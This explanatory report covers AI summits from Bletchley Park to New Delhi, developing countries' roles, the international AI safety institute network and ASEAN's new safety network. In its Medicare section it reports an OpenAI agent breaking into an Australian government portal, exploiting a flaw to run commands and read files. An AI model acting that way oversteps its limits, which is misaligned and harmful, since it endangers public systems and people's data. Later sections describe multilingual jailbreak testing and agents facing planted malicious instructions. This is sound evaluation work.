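# Regional AI Safety Networks and the Voice of Middle-Sized and Developing Countries in Global AI Summits

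## The AI summits and who takes part in them

Since November 2023, governments have met roughly once a year at summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each summit has ended with a joint text that is not legally binding. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop the leading AI systems, while people nearly everywhere use them. Most governments at the summits are therefore negotiating over a technology that their own countries do not make. Some have begun to work through regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and through an international network of AI safety institutes, hoping to have more influence as a group than they would alone.

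A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. The definition in the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model can lose its frontier status when newer models surpass it. An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced models and studies their risks. A middle power is a state that cannot match the United States or China in AI but has the means (money, researchers, a large market, diplomatic standing) to influence how others develop or govern it. Developing countries are low- and middle-income states. India and Brazil are both middle powers and developing countries, while Australia is only a middle power and Mozambique is only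 a developing country.

### The Medicare portal breach

AI models built in one country can affect government systems in another. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software and the web) got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

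The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) put together a timeline from them. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and the agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. In its email to Services Australia, the agency responsible, OpenAI described a flaw that let the model run instructions on the server without an account or password. The model used it to read parts of internal program files and settings, obtain a list of files and create a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

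OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address where the public reports security flaws. Staff there did not see the message until the following afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach a week later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly complained about the company's delay and said investigators would also look at why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

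Australia takes an active part in AI diplomacy. It has endorsed a text at all four summits, joined the small leaders' session on safety testing at Bletchley Park, and has a safety institute. It still got no early warning, because the summit texts encourage developers to be transparent but do not require them to notify a government when a model has entered its systems. Canberra's own handling of OpenAI's email caused part of the delay, and better international rules would not have got the email read sooner. But for the twelve weeks before the email, Australia depended on its own detection, which failed, and on OpenAI's decision about when to write.

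### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, on frontier risk, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating governments named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies in their own countries. They also said that developers of frontier systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States and the United Kingdom announced their AI safety institutes at the summit.

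South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the next meeting, which was held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and covered safety, innovation and inclusivity. The leaders of ten states and the European Union adopted a statement of intent on safety science and a short political declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from a wider group of 27 states and the EU then agreed on the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the most technical document of the series. The ministers listed capabilities that could pose severe risks, including helping with chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would become severe.

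France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The agenda broadened to include digital divides, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) devotes one short paragraph to safety, most of it praise for the work of the two earlier summits.

India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. Bernard Maissen, a senior Swiss official, called it "the first AI summit in the Global South" in NDTV's *Switzerland To Host Next AI Summit, Keen To Learn From India*. The organisers arranged the summit around seven "chakras", or pillars, including wider access to AI resources, skills, science, energy efficiency and trustworthy systems. The resulting New Delhi Declaration opens with a Sanskrit motto about welfare for all.

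The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland's two stated priorities for it are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

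### Who endorsed the texts

The table counts the states on each summit's published list, excluding the EU and other organisations. For Seoul, it uses the ministerial statement, which included more states than the other of the summit's two levels.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | Southeast Asia | Africa | Latin America | Share of the three regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 29% |
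| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 30% |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 57 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 25% |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 30% |

Some of these figures differ from press figures. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, which would bring the total to 29. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave 58 countries. The Élysée's press copy also numbers 58, but it lists Estonia twice. That copy dates from the day itself, and the Élysée expected that more countries might sign in the following hours. For New Delhi, the Indian government first announced 88 endorsers, including organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*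 (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Latin American figure includes Cuba but excludes Guyana, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago, which also endorsed the declaration.

The number of endorsing states from the three regions rose from 8 to 27 in just over two years. Their share of the total barely changed, because endorsements also grew everywhere else, most of all in Europe. Six EU members endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. All 27 members, and the EU itself, endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts. Five of ASEAN's eleven members endorsed the New Delhi text: Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore. Malaysia and Vietnam are on none of the four lists of endorsing states. Only five states from the three regions are on all four: Chile, Indonesia,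 Kenya, Rwanda and Singapore.

The best-documented refusals came from large powers. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the talks in Seoul, but it did not sign the ministerial statement there, The Independent reported. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration. The United States gave no immediate reason. A spokesperson for the British prime minister told Reuters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Russia.

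A smaller state's absence from a list of signatories is harder to interpret. Nigeria signed at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and South Africa and Thailand signed in Paris, but none of the three is on the New Delhi list. Any of them may have objected to the text, failed to get it approved at home in time, or not sent anyone with authority to sign.

### Five grades of participation

An endorsement shows only that a government was willing to put its name to a text. Participation has at least five levels: attending, setting the agenda, drafting, supplying evidence, and carrying out what the meeting agreed. A state need not go through them in order. For example, a country with good test data might supply evidence for years without ever helping to draft a text.

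Attending is the least demanding way to take part in the summits, and it has become fairly common. The Paris statement refers to participants from over 100 countries. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), and roughly a quarter of them did not endorse the declaration.

The host largely sets the agenda by choosing the theme and the guest list. CSIS notes that Seoul used the same invitation list as Bletchley Park, and both hosts invited China only to the ministerial part. The host's priorities also shape the summit texts. The British hosts wanted a summit on frontier risk, which became the subject of the declaration. The Indian hosts wanted to focus on access and development, and the New Delhi text begins with affordable access to AI resources. India is the only developing country among the six past and announced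 hosts.

Countries that want to change the wording of a summit declaration usually have to do so before the summit opens. The EU member states' vote on whether to endorse the Paris statement ended on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit began, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). On 10 February 2026, nine days before leaders gathered in New Delhi, the Council's secretariat sent member states a revised draft of the Indian text, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

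A much smaller group has so far supplied the evidence. On the second day at Bletchley Park, leaders met ten AI companies to discuss the testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The same ten states and the EU signed the statement of intent on safety science in Seoul, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) published. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian state among them, and none is from Africa or Latin America. The ministers in Seoul did give other countries an opening by planning for safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines, and by recognising a need for testing methods that take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity across the globe". A laboratory in California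 is badly placed to judge how a model behaves in Swahili or Khmer, and institutes in Kenya or Cambodia could produce that evidence if they had the staff and access to the models.

The Paris statement announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", with nine founding members, including Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and India. Founding members have some say in how the programme's money is spent, which may matter more to a government such as Kenya's than signing another declaration.

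### What attendance in New Delhi was worth

New Delhi had the highest attendance of the four summits. NDTV reported nearly 300,000 participants, while NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) gives a less well-supported figure of more than 500,000 visitors. Most of these people had no part in negotiating the declaration.

The draft of 10 February is better evidence. It has the same seven headings as the final declaration, in the same order, with the same undertakings under each. The final version only corrects the English ("to fostering" became "to foster", for instance) and replaces placeholders with the names of the endorsing countries. A delegation hoping to amend the text in New Delhi would have been more than a week late. Diplomats normally settle such texts beforehand, and the draft's label, "revised", suggests that governments had already commented on an earlier version. Developing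 countries may well have been among them. But influencing a text this way requires officials who receive drafts, read them and reply within days. EU members had a working party in Brussels for that purpose.

The declaration's content limits what even a successful drafter could have won. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and six times the participants only "take note" of a charter, platform or playbook. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) described a week that was big on investment and thinner on binding commitments, and said that some who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance, with a credible path for middle powers, left with mixed feelings. The words "safety", "regulation", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the declaration, although NDTV credited it with a strong emphasis on safety and regulation. The nearest passage recognises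 "the importance of security in AI systems" and industry-led voluntary measures.

India did, however, get both the United States and China to endorse one text, which the hosts in Seoul and Paris had not managed, and it made access to AI a central topic of the summits. That helped governments whose main worry is that their universities cannot afford computing power. But India achieved this as host, and the other hundred or so countries present did not benefit to the same degree. Governments more worried about incidents like the Medicare breach found the New Delhi text less useful than the one from Bletchley Park, which far fewer developing countries had endorsed. The newcomers did not necessarily cause this decline in attention to safety, since the topic had already shrunk to a paragraph in Paris, under a French presidency.

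### Countries outside the main initiatives

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of outside experts, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report counted how many states were party to seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley and Seoul texts and the principles of the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Seven states were party to all seven, while 118, most of them in what the report calls the global South, were party to none.

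The figure of 118 is now out of date. The New Delhi list has 35 states that are on none of the three earlier summit lists in the table, including Bhutan, Botswana, Tajikistan and Tanzania. Adding New Delhi to the count would lower it by fewer than 35, because some of these states already belonged to another initiative in the sample (Colombia and Costa Rica through the OECD, Russia through the G20), but the result would still be well below 118. The new count would also share a weakness of the original, which treated signing a non-binding declaration as equal to having a seat in a working group on testing.

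The UN has meanwhile opened its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Governments do not depend on a summit host for an invitation to it.

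## The international network of AI safety institutes

In Seoul in May 2024, ten states and the EU signed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched a network of institutes to act on it. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the signatories set no specific goals and listed only what cooperation "may include", such as coordinated research, shared resources and jointly developed tests. On 21 November 2024, the institutes met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Institute Network).

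The network had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU's seat. Kenya had not signed it but received its own seat, which Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, confirmed in September 2024.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced models and share the most relevant results, develop common best practices for testing (partly through joint exercises), and agree on how to interpret test results. Inclusion means sharing information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development", so that more can take part in the science. Each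 priority includes the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member owes the others anything specific. For example, the members did not commit to warning one another about incidents, and Australia's membership did not get it an earlier warning of the Medicare breach.

### A new name without "safety"

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's 9 December announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development, and presents public trust as necessary for AI adoption. It does not explain why the new name omits "safety", which the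 trade publication MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

Two leading members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later removed "safety" from the name of its industry consortium, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The network's old name had presumably become awkward for Washington, and the new one may have made it easier for the Americans to stay. This is an inference from the timing, as the official announcement gives no such reason.

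The two governments also describe the network differently. The British announcement is about trust and shared benefits. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI founded the network and that the Americans take part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A developing country that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing might find the American description harder to endorse than the 2024 mission statement.

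The network's work has also become narrower. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement on how to test models, which the members published in February 2026. Most are sound laboratory practice, such as stating the purpose of a test, describing the methods and reporting the uncertainty. The last is that testers should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

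The network's first best-practice document followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. The Institute Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for independent testers who use existing, automatically scored tests. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which was the third priority in 2024. The members may cover these subjects later, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next. Still, most of the omitted tests bear directly on danger. A ministry deciding whether a chatbot is safe for its hospitals could use the guide to check a contractor's methods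 but would have to look elsewhere for the safety tests themselves.

The members still do safety testing. The full reports on their two largest published exercises came out in January 2026, under the new name, and both examine whether models refuse harmful requests.

### Getting a seat, and what comes with it

In late 2024 the Institute Network had no written procedure for admitting members. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the network at the time as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body in its own right. Two American cabinet members announced Kenya's entry, which suggests how informal the process was. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, so there is no later admission to guide an eleventh country.

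A state could join the network without a finished institute. According to CSIS, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the EU had launched institutes by early 2024, and Canada and South Korea had announced plans for them. France, Kenya and Australia joined before any of them had formally named an institute. The mission statement also covers "government mandated offices", so the minimum seems to have been an invitation and an office with authority to act for the government on AI testing.

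Staffing is the larger burden. CSIS warned that collaboration takes staff time, capacity and possibly money, and that the few officials who understand AI safety already have the G7, the OECD and the UN to attend to. Members can borrow staff, as Australia did for one of the joint exercises when it used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). A country without such an agency would have to hire or train researchers.

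Membership in the network does not require or provide access to unreleased models. Some companies let particular institutes test models before release, and the director of the US institute told CSIS in 2024 that it had commitments from all the leading developers. Each arrangement is between one company and one government. Adan and colleagues advised against extending these arrangements to the whole network, for three reasons. The information is highly sensitive, and some members have weaker cybersecurity than others. The companies, and the British and American institutes, probably prefer to keep control over who sees what. The companies also likely cooperate with the British and American governments partly because those governments have jurisdiction over them, whereas the network cannot pressure anyone.

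Sharing test results is similarly difficult. A company may be less willing to give one institute access to its model if nine others will read the findings, and findings about cyberattacks touch on national security. Members can more easily share testing software, definitions of an AI incident, views on which models need testing, and experience of setting up an institute. Sharing these saves a government that is starting from nothing years of working things out alone, but it does not give the Kenyan government, for example, advance knowledge of what a laboratory in San Francisco is about to release.

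### Testing the same models in ten languages

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run the same safety tests on the same models and compare results. The long reports published on the second and third exercises together show most of what the members do for one another. Both reports list every member except the United States as a participant.

| | Second exercise: languages | Third exercise: agents, fraud and data leaks |
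|---|---|---|
| First results | Paris, February 2025 | Vancouver, July 2025 |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | One larger closed model and one smaller open model, both unnamed |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test items per language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Average share that people judged acceptable | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between automated and human judges | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

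Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, according to the first summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The organisers took existing test prompts covering five kinds of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The institutes translated these from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They used both human and machine translation, had native speakers check the results, and produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

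Singapore's institute tested both models with the prompts in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computer set-up changed the results. A third model served as an automated judge, marking each answer as acceptable or not and noting whether it was a refusal. Human annotators at the participating institutes, each responsible for one to three languages, also reviewed the answers, and their verdict counted when it differed from the automated judge's.

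On those verdicts, safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, so the gap was not confined to languages with little training data. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the other languages, trailing the best of them by up to about 14%.

Jailbreaking produced the weakest results. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. South Korea's institute examined 127 jailbreak prompts that succeeded in only one language, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. A Kenyan or Tanzanian agency buying a chatbot could not learn of this difference from English test scores.

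The models also failed in ways specific to a language. Kenya's team reported answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question, or answered a different question. Sometimes a model refused clearly in English but gave partial help in Kiswahili before refusing. Answers in Farsi and Telugu also contained more invented or meaningless content than answers in the better-resourced languages.

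### Where the automated judge went wrong

Hiring people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so the institutes wanted to know how far an automated judge could replace human annotators. In the second exercise, its ratings differed from the annotators' in 18.9% of Japanese cases, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages, which include English and Kiswahili.

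Those overall rates obscure the more worrying errors, in which the automated judge passed answers that people found unacceptable. Japan's team published a full breakdown for 400 prompts. The judge passed 40 of the 81 answers that people found unacceptable from one model, and 19 of 30 from the other. It never rejected an answer that a person had accepted. Its objections to Japanese answers were therefore reliable, but its approvals, which safety testers mostly rely on, were much less so.

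Disagreements between the automated judge and the human annotator usually arose when an answer opened with a warning and then went on to help. One prompt asked whether the user could have a DNA test done on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what such a test would need. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. The judge also missed some plain refusals in other languages, including a Kiswahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" (sorry, I can't).

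The human verdicts also have weaknesses. Most languages had few annotators. In South Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and individual reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. According to the Japanese team, annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the automated judge had marked it, which may have biased them towards the judge's verdict. If so, their true rate of disagreement with the judge was higher than the published one.

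Translation added errors that no judge could have corrected. Canada's institute found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for infringement in Canada, because the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend rewriting prompts for each culture instead of translating them literally, which takes more work and requires people who know the local law as well as the language.

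The scores come mostly from single runs on two models that are now far behind the frontier, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The institutes treated the scores as secondary to learning how to run such a test.

### Agents are harder to test

The network's third joint testing exercise dealt with AI agents. The United Kingdom led a strand on cybersecurity, which the EU's AI Office helped to run, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with tests in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both strands.

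In Singapore's strand, the institutes translated both the tasks and the simulated tools, such as a pretend file reader or search service. Most of the tasks came from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with matching tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless requests in which a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent was supposed to ignore. In a third group, the request was innocent but vague or risky, such as an instruction to send information to a person when several people had the same name. The agent could pass in that case by asking which person was meant.

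The pass rates were low, from about 33% to 57% across languages for the larger model and from 14% to 35% for the smaller. But an agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or by being unable to operate the tools in one of the innocent but risky tasks. In English, agents failed to execute roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Some execution failures came from translation, when an institute had changed a name in the task but not in the tool. The published pass rate therefore reflects both unsafe behavior and lack of skill, and a government should not read it as a measure of danger.

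English had a slight overall lead, which came from the larger model and disappeared with the smaller one. With 156 tasks per language and one run each, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. South Korea also tested other models and found that larger ones usually passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception in the fraud tasks that it could not explain.

Having learned from the previous round, the organisers used two automated judges and kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. The judges and annotators still disagreed more than before. In one case, the judges classed a request for the agent to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were generally more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter.

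Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which are spoken mostly in developing countries. Automated judging appeals mainly to testers who cannot afford many human readers, so its weaker performance in these languages is bad news for poorer countries. Under the network's July 2026 guide, testers should check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. On this evidence, the sample for Kiswahili would have to be large.

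The network's membership also affects which languages it tests. The institutes chose languages in which their own staff were fluent, and neither exercise included Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Indonesian. India is not a member, but Hindi and Telugu could be tested because other countries' institutes had speakers of those languages. Still, a country outside the network depends on a member institute employing people who speak its languages and choosing to include those languages.

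### Singapore's regional challenge

Singapore has also organised testing that included countries outside the network. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to make a model produce bad answers. Singapore AISI reports that more than 350 participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries tested four language models for stereotypes and bias, in English and in regional languages. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council (2025), the results showed significant socio-economic biases, more prominent in the regional languages than in English.

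The method suits a subject like bias, because someone from the region will recognise an insulting stereotype that a translated prompt would not test for. It is weaker at measuring how common biased answers are, because participants were trying to get them and an ordinary user might see them much less often.

Singapore presents the challenge as supporting the network's joint exercises, though it was not one of them. Organisers elsewhere could copy the format without waiting for membership in the network. They would need access to the models, a budget, and local people willing to spend time on it.

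### Singapore and Kenya

Both countries are founding members, and neither has a frontier laboratory like those in the United States or China. Singapore now helps decide how the joint tests work. It ran the tests in the second exercise and most of those in its strand of the third, wrote the guides for annotators, and led the analysis. The tests ran on Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore that now appears in the network's guide as a place to find existing benchmarks. In 2026, the members published papers on open questions. Singapore's institute wrote the one on testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and Canada and France wrote the others that UK AISI lists.

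Kenya has had a smaller and more specific role. It was the only African country at the founding meeting, where its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it. In *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, published by the national broadcaster KBC, Thigo argued that the network would help to share knowledge and avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation. Kenya's team has since checked and annotated the Kiswahili material and written the ten fraud tasks. The report on the second exercise credits its Kiswahili chapter to "Kenya AISI". The chapter lists observations and examples but gives no counts, whereas Japan's contains the breakdown that exposed the automated judge's errors.

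The two countries have the same kind of seat, so formal rights explain little of the difference. Singapore contributed engineers and software, and was willing to organise the work for everyone else. It also took on the annotation guide, which determines what counts as a refusal in ten languages, without needing a vote. A small state can gain influence this way without a frontier laboratory. But Singapore is rich, so its example is more useful to a country like New Zealand than to one like Rwanda.

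Kenya's contribution suggests a cheaper approach. Public test sets for agents are scarce, and Kenya's fraud tasks became part of the common set that Singapore's institute ran in all nine languages. They made up about one in eight of the fraud tasks in that set, a respectable share for a country that had no institute when it joined. A developing country that knows how swindlers operate in its own mobile-money market has knowledge that the larger institutes lack. However, Kenya supplied material for a test that others had designed, and it is unclear from the published reports how much it influenced the design.

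### Core, associate and observer members

Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues proposed that the network admit more countries by creating three kinds of membership.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute or an equivalent body | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources | Take part in all activities, lead groups, help run the network |
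| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is just beginning | Working groups, some shared resources, a non-voting place in decisions | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies | Particular working groups or projects, some resources | Offer expertise and support public engagement |

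The proposal also included a small secretariat, with permanent places for the countries with the most developed institutes (at that time probably the United Kingdom and the United States) and rotating places for other core members. The main reason for the tiers was that more members would bring legitimacy, money and different views of what can go wrong, but some would have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, which might make it harder for the network to work on the most advanced models. Tiers would also allow the network to deal with China, as an associate or through individual Chinese research bodies, without giving the Chinese government a vote.

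One objection is that developing countries would end up in the lower tiers and stay there, because core status depends on having an institute, which costs money, and the proposal includes no procedure for associates to move up. Under the informal method, Kenya had the same standing as Japan. Had the proposed rules applied in 2024, Kenya would probably have been an associate without a vote, because its government's work was only beginning.

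Adan and colleagues accept that it could be wasteful for every country to set up an institute just to join the network. But if most countries sensibly decide not to, most will never become core members under the proposed criteria, however much they contribute.

However, countries outside the network now have no standing, and it has not admitted any of them in nearly two years of operating informally. An associate could at least join the working groups, where members would draft tests and guidance. Votes may matter less than they seem to in a body that cannot bind anyone. The network already has ranks, since Britain coordinates it, the United States describes itself as the founder, and a few institutes lead the exercises. If the tiers were written down, an outsider would at least know where it stood. Adan and colleagues also suggest joint funding, so that members without much money could still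 contribute. Without such a fund, associates would often not use their right to join working groups.

The objection seems right about votes but weaker about access. Poor cybersecurity is a good reason to keep certain files from a member, rich or poor, but not to deny it a say in which languages the network tests next or who joins. The network could give every member a vote and restrict sensitive material according to public security standards that anyone can try to meet. It would also need to publish the conditions for moving from associate to core membership, and to count contributions such as test data and annotation as well as having an institute. With those changes, tiers would improve on the present arrangement. As first proposed, they would help countries outside the network but give a lower rank to future members in Kenya's position.

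A regional seat would avoid part of the problem. Adan and colleagues mention regional institutes as a way to represent many countries without duplicating work, and *Safer together*, by the think tank The Future Society, treats the EU's membership as a model and recommends early contact with the African Union and ASEAN. France has its own seat alongside the EU's, so Singapore might not have to give up its seat for ASEAN to have one. Germany and Italy have only the shared seat, and their views reach the network only after the EU has combined them with those of other members. Even a shared seat would give Cambodia or Laos more representation than they have now. An ASEAN seat would require a regional body with its own mandate and technical staff. The closest candidate is ASEAN AI Safe, the network that Southeast Asian leaders established in October 2025.

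## The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders established the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe) through a declaration adopted in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia proposed the network and plans to host its permanent office. As of mid-November 2026, there was no public sign that the office had opened. The network does not yet have the technical staff it would need for a seat in the Institute Network.

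### From guidance to a network

ASEAN began with written guidance, adopting the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide sets out principles such as transparency, fairness and accountability for organisations that develop or use AI. In January 2025, the members' digital ministers approved an expanded guide on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and a Responsible AI Roadmap that runs to 2030. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn (2025) called the first guide a baseline standard and said the two later documents gave member states practical tools.

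An official in Laos can learn from this kind of guidance that a hospital's chatbot should be safe and fair, but she still needs someone who can test the chatbot or judge the supplier's own test results.

Each year, the ASEAN chair lists Priority Economic Deliverables, projects it wants members to complete during its term. Malaysia held the chair in 2025 and put the safety network on its list, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) by MyDIGITAL, an agency under Malaysia's Ministry of Digital. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in Bangkok in January 2025. The Malaysian ministry studied the project's feasibility and consulted the other members, working through a centre that MyDIGITAL hosts in collaboration with the World Economic Forum.

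Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, publicly justified the network as a way to turn shared principles into concrete action. Malaysia also had its own reasons. MyDIGITAL describes the network as a key legacy of the chairmanship, and a permanent secretariat would keep an ASEAN office in Kuala Lumpur after the chairmanship passed to another country. The government also wanted a reputation for building AI. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched a Malaysian AI system called ILMU at the August 2025 summit where Kao spoke about the coming declaration, according to Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025).

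The one-year chairmanship may also have influenced the project's form. Leaders can adopt a declaration within a year, but hiring a team to test models takes longer and needs money that the other members would have had to approve.

Researchers had raised related ideas, including the regional institutes that Adan and colleagues mentioned in late 2024. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (2025), a long report from the Washington think tank Brookings, covered ASEAN's ten members at the time and Timor-Leste, and made recommendations for the region. Malaysia's project did not start with this report, which came out in August 2025, seven months after the ministers had endorsed the project.

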